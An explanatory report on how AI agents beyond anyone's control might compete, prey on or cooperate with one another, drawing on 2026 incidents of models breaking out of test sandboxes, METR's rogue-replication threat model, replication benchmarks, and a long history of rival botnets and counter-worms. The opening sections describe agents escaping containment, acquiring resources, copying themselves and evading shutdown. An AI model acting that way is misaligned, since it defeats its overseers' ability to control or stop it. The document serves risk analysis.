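# How AI agents outside anyone's control would compete, prey on one another and cooperate

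## What independently released agents are and what is known about them

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps without a person directing each one. The model alone only takes in text and produces more text. The software around it, called a harness, turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, explains that the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Most agents now in use write code, process documents or answer customers for a company that can switch them off.

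Independently released agents are AI agents that were launched by, or escaped from, different parties. They have no common controller, and nobody can reliably stop them. If several of them ran on the same computers and networks, they would need the same processor time, memory and money. They might shut one another out, live off one another or work together. Nobody has publicly documented a population of such agents, so most of what researchers know about these outcomes comes from other kinds of programs and from agents that still had an owner.

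Agents with different owners already interact. Reid and colleagues sort interactions between agents by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may run every agent, several organisations may agree on rules for a shared platform, or the agents may interact over public infrastructure with no central authority, which they call an open environment. Even there, Reid and colleagues assume that some organisation governs at least one of the agents, an assumption that fails for independently released agents.

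A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run many copies of the model at once. Each running copy is called an instance. Instances that share weights tend to behave alike, even when different people started them with different instructions. A host is a computer or account whose resources a program or agent uses, such as a rented server, a phone or a cloud account with credit in it.

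An agent's independence depends largely on where its weights are stored. An agent that sends its requests to a company's model over the internet stops working when the company closes the account, while an agent with its own copy of the weights doesn't need an account. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, notes that an agent spread over many small devices would have no central point at which to shut it off.

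### Which kinds of rogue activity have happened

During 2026, the phrase "rogue AI" came to cover several quite different events. In October, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguished four types. In a break-in, an AI system gains access to someone else's computers without permission. In a breakout, it gets past the sandbox, the closed environment in which its developers or testers meant to keep it. In a full escape, the model would run somewhere its developer could no longer reach. In an infiltration, an AI system with legitimate access to an organisation would use that access against it. When Sourbut wrote, break-ins and breakouts had happened, while full escape and infiltration were still hypothetical, "but perhaps nearby".

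The evidence for the two that had happened is solid because the developers and testers reported it themselves. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how the model-sharing platform Hugging Face announced an autonomous attack on its systems in July, and how OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK AI Security Institute then reported that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its safety evaluations. Anthropic found four incidents of its own. It disclosed three on July 30, after an automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. That search had missed a batch of transcripts, which included a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481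 million transcripts.

Nothing published since October appears to change Sourbut's division. In early December, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) was still discussing agents that had broken out of evaluations and reached real systems over the summer. Verma argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. Anthropic's January incident supports her argument, since the company took half a year or more to find it in its own records. The lack of a known full escape therefore doesn't establish that none has happened, though a model that had left its developer's machines and was copying itself would presumably be harder to overlook than a single bad test run.

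### Rogue replication

The best-known account of how a full escape might grow into something larger comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. In July 2023, under its earlier name ARC Evals, METR proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), it concerned agents' capacity to acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties. An agent would have counted even if it only set up further agents on a company's paid service, without taking its own weights. In 2024 METR proposed a second threat model, "rogue replication". *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits it with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat.

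Rogue replication has four stages. A model first spreads beyond its developers' control. Its instances then obtain computing resources, by paying for them or taking them. They use those resources to run more instances, and the population grows as long as it gains hosts faster than it loses them. Finally, the population avoids shutdown for long enough to matter. The stages depend on one another, so defenders need to block only one, but they must do so for every copy.

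Such a chain includes only one population of agents and the people trying to stop it. A second population would affect two of the stages, because it would compete for the same computing resources and could shut down some of the first population's agents. It might also make both stages easier if the two populations traded what they had.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's tests, described in *RepliBench*, showed that no model could yet complete every step needed to replicate, although the best one had a better than even chance of success, given ten tries, on 15 of 20 families of tasks. In May 2026 Air and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had installed a working copy of a model on another machine in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. Zhou and Freeman found that some stronger models can already replicate from start to finish in simplified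 tests, and they expect small models to match these by the end of 2026.

Those figures measure capability, which Air and colleagues distinguish from propensity, meaning whether a system tries to replicate. They told their agents to replicate, and the target machines were easy, without layers of defence. The evidence on propensity is thinner. Air and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when operational pressures gave them a reason to. In *RepliBench*, by contrast, some models skipped or refused steps that seemed ethically dubious.

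Opinions differ widely on how big such a population could become and how much harm it would do. The UK AI Security Institute says the harm could range from "a minor annoyance", like a malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) classes autonomous replication as an existential risk because people might permanently lose control. Part of the disagreement is about growth rates. Zhou and Freeman suggest that a population on household devices would double in days. If no copies were removed, one instance would become about a thousand in a month if the population doubled every three days, but only about twenty if it doubled every seven. The population's size would also depend on how fast defenders or other agents removed copies, which nobody has measured.

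### The objection to the word "rogue"

Several commentators think that words such as "rogue" and "escape" are misleading when applied to AI. Glyn Moody, in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), calls "rogue" one of the "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" that suit headlines and hide the real issues. Fortune (2026) carried a similar complaint about saying that models "escape", as if they had been prisoners. A cybersecurity expert makes the most specific case in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, arguing that people built a test that rewarded reaching an objective, relaxed the usual security controls to run it, and underestimated the model. The model then did more or less what they had told it to do. On this view, neither the model's capability nor its poor containment proves that it chose to leave.

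This account of the 2026 incidents seems largely right, and it is a useful caution against reading a desire for freedom into them. The incidents are still serious. The same expert thought security professionals should worry about the long sequence of actions the models sustained across several systems. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls the Hugging Face incident the clearest warning shot so far.

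Whether an agent is independently released does not depend on intent. If a criminal launches an agent with instructions to spread and it then stops responding to commands, it is beyond anyone's control even though it is still doing what it was told. Air and colleagues consider both deliberate release by people and replication on an agent's own initiative, and agents from either route could end up on the same host. Verbs such as "compete" and "cooperate" need the same care, and Reid and colleagues use them to describe patterns of behaviour and their effects, without making any claim about what goes on inside the system.

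### How two agents on one host can affect each other

Ecologists classify interactions between species by how each one fares compared with how it would have fared without the other. The same scheme works fairly well for software. Suppose two agents, A and B, come from different sources and run on one server, where either would finish ten jobs a day if it were alone. The figures below are invented and show only the direction of each effect.

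| Interaction | What happens on the server | Jobs finished by A | Jobs finished by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Both run at once and slow each other down | 4 | 4 |
| Predation | A deletes B and spends the computing credit that B had built up | 14 | 0 |
| Parasitism | B gets part of its own work done by A's processes | 7 | 13 |
| Mutualism | A has spare storage, B has spare credit, and they trade | 12 | 12 |

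Competition harms both parties. Predation and parasitism benefit one party and harm the other, but a parasite, unlike a predator, needs its victim to keep running. Mutualism benefits both parties.

Eviction, in which one program removes or locks out another to have the host to itself, is harder to classify. Suppose A evicts B and then finishes only nine jobs a day, because keeping B out takes some effort. Compared with a server that B had never reached, A has lost a little and B has lost everything, so this is the most extreme form of competition. Compared with sharing the server, A has gone from four jobs a day to nine. Once B has arrived, the second comparison is the relevant one for A, and it explains why eviction can benefit A even though both programs would have been better off had they never met.

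Gains and losses also depend on whether we count individual instances or all copies of a model. If A and B are instances of the same model, deleting B is a loss to that instance but possibly not to the population of copies. The table also leaves out the server's owner, who pays for the electricity in every interaction listed. An interaction that is good for both agents may be the worst one for the owner, and a fight between them may wreck the server.

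### Why the evidence is indirect

To learn directly how independently released agents would compete, prey on one another and cooperate, researchers would need to observe several populations of them for long enough to see which ones lasted. No such populations are known to exist, and creating them on open networks would be reckless. The available evidence comes from three cases that each share some features with such populations.

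Rival malware families, each a group of malicious programs descended from the same code, have fought over the same computers for decades. Their fights are the only long record of programs from hostile parties competing for real computers while defenders work against all of them. This record can show which tactics work on real machines and what happens to the machines' owners. But human authors wrote the rivalry into the code, so a malware family that removes its competitors shows what its author found profitable, and an AI agent in the same position might act differently. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI replicator, unlike ordinary malware, could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own.

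Digital organisms are small self-copying programs that mutate and compete inside a simulated computer. The best-known example is Tierra, a system from around 1990. Because nobody writes the organisms' interactions in advance, these systems can show which interactions arise from copying, variation and scarcity alone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a reason to expect something similar among AI agents: copies that are better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference would replace less capable ones. How strongly this selection would act on agents is an open question. Exact copies of a model's weights do not vary by themselves, so variation would have to come from changed instructions, accumulated memory or further training. Unlike AI agents, digital organisms are also tiny and cannot plan or bargain.

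Language-model agents can do both, and experiments and incidents involving them are the most closely comparable evidence. They show what current models do when they meet a rival process or find a way to contact another agent. But these were short episodes on machines that somebody controlled, often involving many instances of one company's model working on tasks the company had set. Behaviour that appears within a week of testing may not last through months of competition for hosts. Selection, the process by which variants that survive and spread become more common, has had almost no time to act on such agents.

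## How rival malware families drive each other off machines

Malicious programs have been deleting one another from infected computers for more than twenty years. Most of these programs build botnets, which are networks of infected computers or other devices (bots) controlled by one operator. An operator can use thousands of bots to flood a website with junk traffic until it stops working, which is called a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack. The operator can then demand payment, or sell such attacks as a service. Operators also sell access to the bots' internet connections, so that a customer's activity appears to come from a stranger's home. Operators earn more from larger botnets in both cases, so they compete for devices.

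Competition between malware families matters to everyone else mainly because it can change the number of infected machines. A program that removes its rivals might reduce that number. It might also only change who controls the machines, or start a race between malware authors that produces more malware than before.

### What two programs on one host use up

Criminals who infect a home router usually start by uninstalling any malware already on it, according to Hilt, Mercês and colleagues in *Worm War*, a study by the security company Trend Micro. A router can carry several infections at once, but Hilt and colleagues say the criminals remove rival malware because they don't want to share the router's bandwidth.

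Bandwidth is the clearest example of a resource that two programs use up. In *The $30 attack box*, a slide presentation from the network company Nokia, Meyer (2026) puts the average connection of a North American bot at 482 megabits per second in the spring of 2025, up from 275 a year earlier. If two operators attack through the same connection at the same time, each gets about half of it. They could take turns, since attacks are short. Of the commands that the security company Bitsight recorded while tracking a large botnet called Aisuru, 98% were for attacks of sixty seconds. But in *Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026), Bitsight also counted an average of about 1,559 attack commands a day over three weeks in early 2026, which is more than one a minute. Some commands may not have used every bot, but an operator that busy has little idle time to leave to a rival.

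Processing power is even harder to share. A program that mines cryptocurrency calculates around the clock and earns in proportion to how many calculations it completes, so a second miner on the same processor reduces the first one's earnings as long as both are running.

Other things on a host don't run out. Two programs can copy the same stolen password, although it may sell for less the second time. The security weakness that let the first program in is still there for the next one, unless somebody closes it, so a program that removes a rival often blocks the way in as well. *The FBI Destroyed an Internet Weapon, but Criminals Picked Up the Pieces* (McMillan, 2025) reports that such machines can often join only one botnet at a time. This is probably because operators lock each other out, so it doesn't contradict Trend Micro's point that a device could run both rivals' malware.

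Two malware programs on one machine also share the risk of being noticed. Hilt and colleagues point out that security products often blacklist an internet address once it has taken part in an active botnet, and its owner then has trouble reaching parts of the internet. Anyone renting that connection from a criminal would have the same trouble. In October 2025 KrebsOnSecurity, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that Aisuru's operators had rebuilt their botnet to rent out hundreds of thousands of devices in this way, as a quieter and more sustainable business than attacks. An operator with that business would have a reason to remove other malware that attracts attention, even from a device with enough bandwidth for both.

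### Netsky against Bagle and Mydoom, 2004

The first large fight was between email worms, programs that send copies of themselves to addresses they find on an infected computer. Mydoom and Bagle were already spreading when Netsky appeared in mid-February 2004. According to *Year 2004*, a history by the antivirus company Kaspersky, Netsky deleted known versions of Mydoom from the computers it reached and could later delete Bagle too. Later versions of the worms targeted each other.

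The rival malware writers also left messages for each other in their code. Datamation quoted one in Netsky that read "We kill malware writers" and a reply in Bagle that began "Hey Netsky… Don't ruin our business." The two sides may have had different motives. Netsky's author turned out to be a German teenager, and a later article in the trade magazine CRN attributed the worm to a wish for notoriety. The reply in Bagle suggests that its author was worried about income.

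New versions came out quickly. Kaspersky's *Virus-Writers Declare War On Each Other* (2004) reported five in three hours on March 3: two of Bagle, two of Mydoom and one of Netsky. Mail & Guardian's *A nest of worms on the internet* (2004) counted six new Bagle variants and two of Netsky in four days. According to figures from the email security company MessageLabs in eWeek's *Beating the Bagle, Netsky Plague* (2004), Netsky.D was in one of every 19 emails at its peak, and the company intercepted more than 1.5 million copies within days. Kaspersky estimated that the most successful versions of the three worms generated 80 to 90% of all malicious traffic during March and April.

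No count of infected computers before and after the fight seems to exist, so it isn't possible to say how many passed from one malware family to another. The nearest substitute is the share of email that carried malware. ITPro's *Fastest-spreading email worm 'MyDoom' turns five* puts it at one message in 130 before Mydoom and one in 12 at the peak of its outbreak. Most of that elevenfold rise came from Mydoom's own spread, so it can't be attributed to the rivalry. The rivalry didn't undo the rise either, as the share fluctuated but never really fell below one in 60 until early 2006, two years after Netsky had started deleting its competitors. One infected computer can send thousands of messages, so these figures can't be converted into a number of machines, but they make it unlikely that the worms were clearing each other off computers.

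The rivalry's effect on the number of variants is better supported. SC Media's *The biggest worms in the world*, looking back on the year, concluded that the rivalry "drove the number of variants up very rapidly". This is plausible because Netsky could delete only the versions of Mydoom that its author knew about, so a new version would survive until Netsky's author caught up. Antivirus companies also put worm authors under pressure to release new versions, though, so some of the variants would have appeared without any rival. All three families were still evolving when SC Media wrote.

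### Zotob and Bozori in 2005, and the trojans of 2007

In the summer of 2005, several worms began exploiting the same weakness in Windows 2000 within days of each other. A spokesperson for the software company Computer Associates counted at least three groups using it over 72 hours, according to CRN's *Bot Battle Brewing*. One of the newest worms, Bozori, disabled an Esbot worm and two earlier versions of a worm called Zotob if it found them on a computer. Some antivirus companies considered Bozori a version of Zotob, which would mean it was disabling earlier versions of the same worm.

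Experts disagreed about whether this was a war. Alex Shipp of MessageLabs saw "competing factions" fighting for control of botnets, with the businesses whose networks went down as collateral damage. Gunter Ollmann of Internet Security Systems thought it was routine. He believed bot authors always disable other known bots on machines they have taken, to keep control of those machines rather than to raid anyone else's botnet.

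Ollmann's reading is more careful and fits most of what followed. An author who wants to keep control of a machine has to remove other programs from it, even if he has no quarrel with their owners. Eviction for this purpose has limited public benefit. If a worm removes rivals only from computers it has just infected, each eviction leaves the number of infected computers unchanged. CRN gave no figure for how many machines passed from one author's control to another's.

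Techdirt's *Botnet vs. Botnet* (2007) described a botnet whose program disabled competing trojans, which are malicious programs disguised as something harmless. The people behind the displaced trojans retaliated with a denial-of-service attack on a machine where their rivals stored files. The article did not name the programs. The large families that spread by email at the time included Warezov, Zhelatin (better known as the Storm worm) and Bagle, which had outlasted the fight of 2004, and antivirus researchers regarded them as competitors. The article suggested that scammers might be fighting over old victims because they were running out of new ones. It gave no figures to support this, and there don't appear to be any for the contest among the three families.

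The 2007 attack targeted the servers of the people who controlled the infected computers, rather than the computers themselves. *Turf War* (Wesemann, 2009) described a program that didn't delete its competitors but stopped the infected computer from connecting to about 200 internet domains, which seemed to belong to rival malware. The computer may then still contain two or more infections, only one of which can receive orders. This is arguably worse for its owner than if the program had deleted its rivals. Wesemann wished that the two sides would fight each other directly, "without involving us bystanders".

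### Mirai and the contest for household devices

In 2016 the contest moved to routers, security cameras and video recorders. A computer science student from New Jersey, with some help, wrote Mirai to make money from attacks on online games. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that Mirai quickly outcompeted every other DDoS botnet of its day and kept the KrebsOnSecurity site offline for nearly four days by flooding it with 620 gigabits of traffic per second, a record at the time.

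Hilt and colleagues found that Mirai's original code could shut down competing programs and that its default settings named one of them, a malware family called Anime. Mirai's author soon published the code, and anyone who copied it could change the list of programs to remove. Many people did, and later versions of Mirai often removed other versions, even though they shared code, because each served the interests of whoever had launched it.

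Two older families then acquired the same ability. Kaiten's code had been public since 2001 and Qbot had been active since 2008, but Hilt and colleagues found only their more recent variants removing other malware. Eviction seems to have spread because a program without it would lose its devices to programs that had it. By the end of 2019, a botnet program called Momentum carried a list of 438 of its competitors' process names. Sellers advertised the feature too. For a little over $150, a beginner could buy a private botnet program with setup, a password-guessing tool and a component for removing rivals. Simpler botnets cost as little as $5 a month to rent.

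Cheap tools brought in people with little skill and strong local grudges. One group, San Calvicie, used a botnet to attack rival communities of Grand Theft Auto players. According to gaming forum posts collected by Hilt and colleagues, its leader also attacked competitors who sold DDoS services until they agreed to sell their servers, and then sometimes shut the servers down. Without the rivalry, these attacks would have had no purpose.

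Nobody knows how many household devices were infected during these years. Hilt and colleagues say routers are too numerous and scattered for anyone to see every infected one, so they rely on indirect signs. Trend Micro's software recorded 9.2 million attempts to guess router passwords in January 2019 and 249 million in December. Many of those attempts must have failed, and a single bot can make thousands, so infections need not have grown 27-fold. The number of household devices that tried to open remote sessions on others is a more direct measure. It peaked at almost 16,000 in one week, counting only activity that Trend Micro could see. Both measures suggest growth during a period when all three leading families had versions that removed their rivals.

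A botnet can also shrink without anyone evicting it. Hilt, McArdle and colleagues, in *Uncleanable and Unkillable*, followed the Hide 'n' Seek family, which blocked other infections on the devices it reached. It had a few thousand infections in 2018 and around a hundred in September 2020. The researchers thought its owners had probably abandoned it. Someone who didn't look at what the owners were doing could easily mistake a decline like this for a defeat by Mirai.

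### Cryptocurrency miners on cloud servers

Mining programs have the strongest motive to evict rivals, because each one uses up processing power that the others want. They also prefer cloud servers to home routers. A router has a weak processor, while a cloud server may have dozens of processor cores and an owner who pays by the hour. In 2019 the security firm Intezer described how programs from the Pacha group searched poorly secured cloud servers for miners from a rival group, Rocke, and shut them down. Other mining groups have since done much the same.

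When one miner removes another from a server, the owner's bill can stay almost the same. If each miner was using half of the server's processing power, the survivor can expand to use all of it. The server still runs at full load, but the survivor's operators now receive all the coins. There seems to be no public count of how many servers passed from one group to another, or how many ended up with no miner at all.

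Rival miners are probably a better guide to AI agents than rival DDoS botnets, at least for agents that run their own model on the host. A capable model takes up a large share of a machine's memory and processing power for as long as it runs, and one server might not have room for two. Agents that send their requests to a company's model need very little from the host and would have less reason to fight over it. They might still compete for the accounts that pay for the model.

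### What happened when the authorities removed Rapper Bot

In August 2025 US prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man from Oregon with running Rapper Bot, a botnet for hire that had knocked the social network X offline that March. The authorities also seized its control servers. That left its bots without an operator, but the infected machines still had the weaknesses that Rapper Bot had exploited.

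Other operators took the devices almost at once. As many as 95,000 became available, according to McMillan, and the Google engineer Damian Menscher described a free-for-all to take them over "as fast as possible". The operators of Aisuru, which had competed directly with Rapper Bot, got more than a quarter. Roland Dobbins, an engineer at the network security company Netscout, told KrebsOnSecurity that the remaining botnets had divided up the devices. He said that even if an owner restarted and cleaned a device, something else would generally reinfect it within minutes of it going back online.

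The seizure therefore changed who controlled many of the machines. How many it actually freed is unknown. Nobody has published figures for the nearly three quarters that Aisuru did not take, although Dobbins' account suggests that few stayed clean for long. Aisuru's operators were pleased enough to joke about it. One of them took the arrested man's name as an online alias to mock him, as the Chinese security company XLab reported in *The Most Powerful Ever?*

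Attacks then got much bigger. Aisuru's had already exceeded 11 terabits per second in May, before the seizure. They passed 22 in late September and reached 29.6 on October 6. KrebsOnSecurity reported that some internet providers were seeing so much outgoing attack traffic from their own customers that service suffered for neighbouring customers. The removal of Rapper Bot may not explain all of this, but CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet's swift rise to 2M infected devices agitates security researchers* reports that Chris Formosa, a researcher at the telecommunications company Lumen, said the seizure and arrest paved the way for Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf to reach full strength.

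The captured devices probably played a smaller role. A quarter of 95,000 is about 24,000, or 8% of the roughly 300,000 devices that XLab attributed to Aisuru in September. That many extra devices wouldn't make an attack nearly three times as large unless they had exceptionally fast connections. Aisuru also had other sources of growth. In April, its operators reportedly broke into a router manufacturer's update server and used it to infect more devices. The October flood may also have come from several botnets belonging to the same people.

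Kimwolf's growth had even less to do with Rapper Bot's old devices. It spread mainly to cheap Android television boxes inside home networks, which earlier botnets had been unable to reach. Formosa called them an "untapped population". By the middle of October, Kimwolf had about 800,000 devices, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*. The estimates below come from organisations that observe different parts of the internet, and they don't always agree.

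| Botnet | Period | Estimated devices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapper Bot | Early 2025 | 30,000 to 50,000 | Meyer |
| Rapper Bot | August 2025, at the seizure | Up to 95,000 | McMillan |
| Aisuru | Mid-2025 | 300,000 to 500,000 | Meyer |
| Aisuru | September 2025 | About 300,000 | XLab |
| Kimwolf | Mid-October 2025 | About 800,000 | Security Affairs |
| Kimwolf | January 2026 | More than 2 million | KrebsOnSecurity |
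| Kimwolf | At its peak | About 3 million active | Meyer |

Within months, Kimwolf was about thirty times as large as even the highest estimate for Rapper Bot. Competition over existing bots can explain who controlled the first hundred thousand devices, but the next two or three million came from the discovery of a way to reach new devices.

### Takedowns and rivals in 2026

On March 19, 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. The four botnets had together infected more than three million devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026). Bitsight was recording Aisuru's commands and saw them fall from 686 to zero overnight. Aisuru returned three weeks later with an average of 521 attack commands a day, a third of its earlier rate, and had still not recovered by the summer.

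This worked better than removing Rapper Bot, at least against the botnet that Bitsight measured. That is possibly because the authorities acted against several of the largest competitors at once, leaving fewer experienced operators to take over the abandoned devices. But Bitsight counted commands, not devices, and devices that stopped taking commands from Aisuru may now be under someone else's control.

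StormWall, which sells protection against DDoS attacks, found that removing Aisuru and Kimwolf had not improved the DDoS situation in Russia, according to CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026). StormWall has a commercial interest in the threat remaining serious, but new botnets did appear around the time of the takedown. Meyer lists three in March alone, one of them on the day after the takedown, and another that attacked at 2.6 terabits per second from about 80,000 sources.

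Meyer attributes these newcomers to a "land rush" that began once Kimwolf had shown a way to reach devices inside home networks, rather than to the takedown. The timing supports him. KrebsOnSecurity reports that copycats were already competing for the same devices after a security firm disclosed Kimwolf's method on January 2, more than two months before the authorities acted. Across all the botnets Nokia follows, the number of devices active on a given day rose from 1 million to 8 million in a year, despite intense competition throughout.

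The newcomers evict each other. *The invisible warzone*, by Davila, Navarrete and Santos of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes several botnets fighting over the same smart TVs and set-top boxes, with installers that uninstall named rivals. It is the advance summary of a talk scheduled for a security conference in October. The source code of one botnet program, TuxBot, contained a language model's reasoning in its comments. A model had helped to write the program, but people still decided what it was for.

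Some operators seem to have targeted a rival's whole botnet. The people behind Kimwolf claimed to have broken into the system that controlled Badbox 2.0, a competing botnet of Android devices. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) at first doubted the claim but took it more seriously after investigating email addresses in a screenshot. An operator who takes over a rival's control system may gain all the rival's devices without having to remove malware from each one. An escaped AI agent with no central controller would be harder to capture this way, but a group of agents that relied on a common account or server would have the same weakness.

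Apparent rivals may belong to the same operation. Researchers at Nokia expected to find one criminal operation behind the record attacks of 2025 but found five botnets, including the four in the March takedown. Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026) explains that the botnets shared lists of passwords, some servers and an unusual modification to their encryption, and that the researchers came to see apparently unrelated botnets as a single operation disguised as several. The operators had set them up so that the loss of one would leave the others running.

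JackSkid was one of the five, yet its installer removes six rival programs by name, according to a joint analysis by Nokia Deepfield and Comcast. It also removes older versions of JackSkid. One of the six rivals is Lorikazz, which reuses the design of Kimwolf's control system. Davila and colleagues could not tell whether Kimwolf's own operators had built Lorikazz or another group had obtained their code. If Kimwolf's operators built it, one part of a criminal operation has been evicting another; otherwise, the eviction is a real contest between programs with shared ancestry. The same uncertainty would arise with AI agents, because two agents with identical weights could belong to one operator or to two enemies. An outsider who saw one delete the other might not be able to tell whether an operator was upgrading its own agent or attacking an enemy's.

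## Programs released to hunt other programs

Most of the botnet programs that deleted one another did so because their operators wanted the machine. A counter-worm is a self-spreading program released to remove another worm or protect the hosts that worm targets, whether or not the counter-worm's author has any use for those hosts. *On the Performance Evaluation of Encounter-based Worm Interactions Based on Node Characteristics* (2007) calls such a program a predator and the worm it removes its prey.

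On a single machine, predation and eviction can look identical, because in both cases one program deletes another. The surviving program's later behavior usually distinguishes them. A mining program that has removed its rival starts mining, while a counter-worm does little except look for the next machine. This test can fail, because a counter-worm may spread for months before its author starts using the machines.

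### Creeper and Reaper

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper to demonstrate that a program could move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson, better known for inventing email, changed Creeper so that it sometimes copied itself. He then wrote Reaper, which went from computer to computer to find and stop copies of Creeper.

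In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, Tomlinson said he wrote Reaper in response to the possibility that a self-copying program with a bug could keep copying itself and jumping between sites forever. He also said he wrote it purely for the satisfaction of having done it.

Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines, because only that many ARPANET sites ran the right operating system. The people running those machines had given permission for the software that Creeper and Reaper used to travel. Tomlinson said Creeper had caused no unintended problems, and he mentioned none from Reaper. The one difficulty he recalled was telling when Reaper had finished its job, and with 28 machines it could keep a list and visit them all. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could reduce the number of viruses, Tomlinson said, after what he described as 45 seconds' thought,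 that he didn't think it was practical.

### Welchia against Blaster, 2003

The Blaster worm began spreading on August 11, 2003, through a weakness in Windows that Microsoft had already fixed but many users had not patched. A week later somebody released Welchia, also known as Nachi, which used the same weakness. Welchia deleted any copy of Blaster it found on a computer, then tried to download Microsoft's patch. It was set to remove itself at the start of 2004. Its author seems to have wanted to clean up after Blaster and stop it from coming back.

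Welchia searched for new computers so aggressively that its traffic clogged networks. It disrupted check-in at Air Canada and used up much of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. Organisations that had already patched their computers suffered the congestion without gaining anything from Welchia.

There doesn't appear to be a reliable count of the computers Welchia cleaned. It didn't eliminate Blaster, which was still circulating a year after its release, by which time Welchia was supposed to have deleted itself. The owners of many computers that Welchia patched would probably have installed the patch themselves, since Blaster had been widely reported by then.

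### The self-appointed protectors of household devices

The case for counter-worms was stronger for routers and cameras, because hardly anyone updates them. Wifatch, active by 2014, removed known malware from these devices, shut off a remote login service that other malware used, and left a message advising the owner to change the password. In 2015 the security company Symantec estimated that Wifatch had reached tens of thousands of devices, and had not seen it do anything malicious. Its creators then published most of the code and said they had meant to protect people, but they had kept a way to send the devices new commands.

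Hajime appeared in October 2016, within weeks of Mirai's largest attacks, and competed for many of the same devices. Once on a device, it blocked four of the channels that malware commonly used to get in. In a message sent to the infected devices, its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker who protects systems.

Much more is known about Hajime's size than about any other counter-worm's. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, counted its bots every few minutes for four months in 2018. The count stayed near 40,000 until late March, when Hajime's author enabled it to infect another kind of router. The average rose from 42,674 in the last hour before most bots picked up the update to 71,026 in the next hour, and the count exceeded 93,000 a day later. After another addition in May it peaked at 95,746, then fell to about 42,000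 by the end of the month.

The totals stayed steady despite rapid turnover. About 2,000 bots joined and 2,000 left in every 20-minute period, so in roughly seven hours the botnet gained and lost as many bots as it contained. The median bot lasted about five hours. Herwig and colleagues suspected that devices were restarting and then being reinfected, but they couldn't confirm it. Bots in the United States had shorter lives than those in India or Brazil, the opposite of what they expected from how often routers restart in those countries. Hajime protected devices only for short periods, since a device it had left was presumably open to Mirai again.

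Hajime may have contributed to Mirai's decline, but nobody has measured how many devices it kept Mirai from infecting. Earlier researchers, counting in a similar way, estimated that Mirai had 200,000 to 300,000 bots for much of 2016 and 100,000 in 2017. Mirai may also have shrunk because its published code had split into competing versions and because owners and internet providers were replacing or fixing devices.

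Hajime had launched no attacks by the time of the study, but it did produce a great deal of unwanted traffic. Herwig and colleagues found traces of about 125 million failed attempts to use one weakness in routers, which Mirai had begun exploiting a month before Hajime did. Hajime, the protector, accounted for 96.6% of them and Mirai for 3.3%. The comparison covers only that weakness, and Mirai may have relied more on others.

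BrickerBot, which became known in April 2017, protected the internet by destroying the devices. It damaged their stored software so badly that many owners had to replace the devices. Its author, who used the name Janit0r, called the campaign "Internet Chemotherapy" and claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices by the end of that year. Nobody has verified the total. Janit0r also claimed responsibility for an outage in India that affected about 60,000 modems. Of the four programs, BrickerBot probably had the most lasting effect on each device it hit, because a disabled camera can't join Mirai. It was also the only one that left owners worse off than a typical botnet would have, since a camera infected with Mirai usually still works as a camera.

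The last of the group, Fbot, appeared in 2018. Researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 found it removing a cryptocurrency miner from Android devices and apparently doing nothing else. Yet Fbot shared code with Mirai, including the part that launches attacks. A later version had infected more than 24,000 devices by early 2019, and the same researchers eventually described Fbot as an ordinary attack botnet. Its author may have intended to protect the devices at first, or may equally have been removing a competitor before starting to use them.

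### A model of predator and prey

Toyoizumi and Kara (2002), in *Predators*, described counter-worms with the Lotka-Volterra equations, which biologists use for populations of predators and prey. Their predator copies itself only after it has removed a virus. If *x* is the number of machines with the virus and *y* is the number of predators, then

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *axy*

d*y*/d*t* = *bxy*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Without predators, the virus population grows in proportion to its size, at rate *r*. The product *xy* represents encounters, since doubling either population doubles the chances for a predator to find a virus. The constant *a* sets how many viruses those encounters remove, and *b* sets how many new predators they produce.

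The first equation can be rewritten as *x*(*r* − *ay*), so the virus keeps growing until there are more than *r*/*a* predators. In one of Toyoizumi and Kara's examples, *r* is 2 and both *a* and *b* are 1/100, which puts the turning point at 200 predators. The example starts with 100 infected machines and one predator, and the virus is on about 960 machines by the time there are 200 predators. It then declines towards zero, leaving about 1,570 predators, which occupy more machines than the virus ever did at one time.

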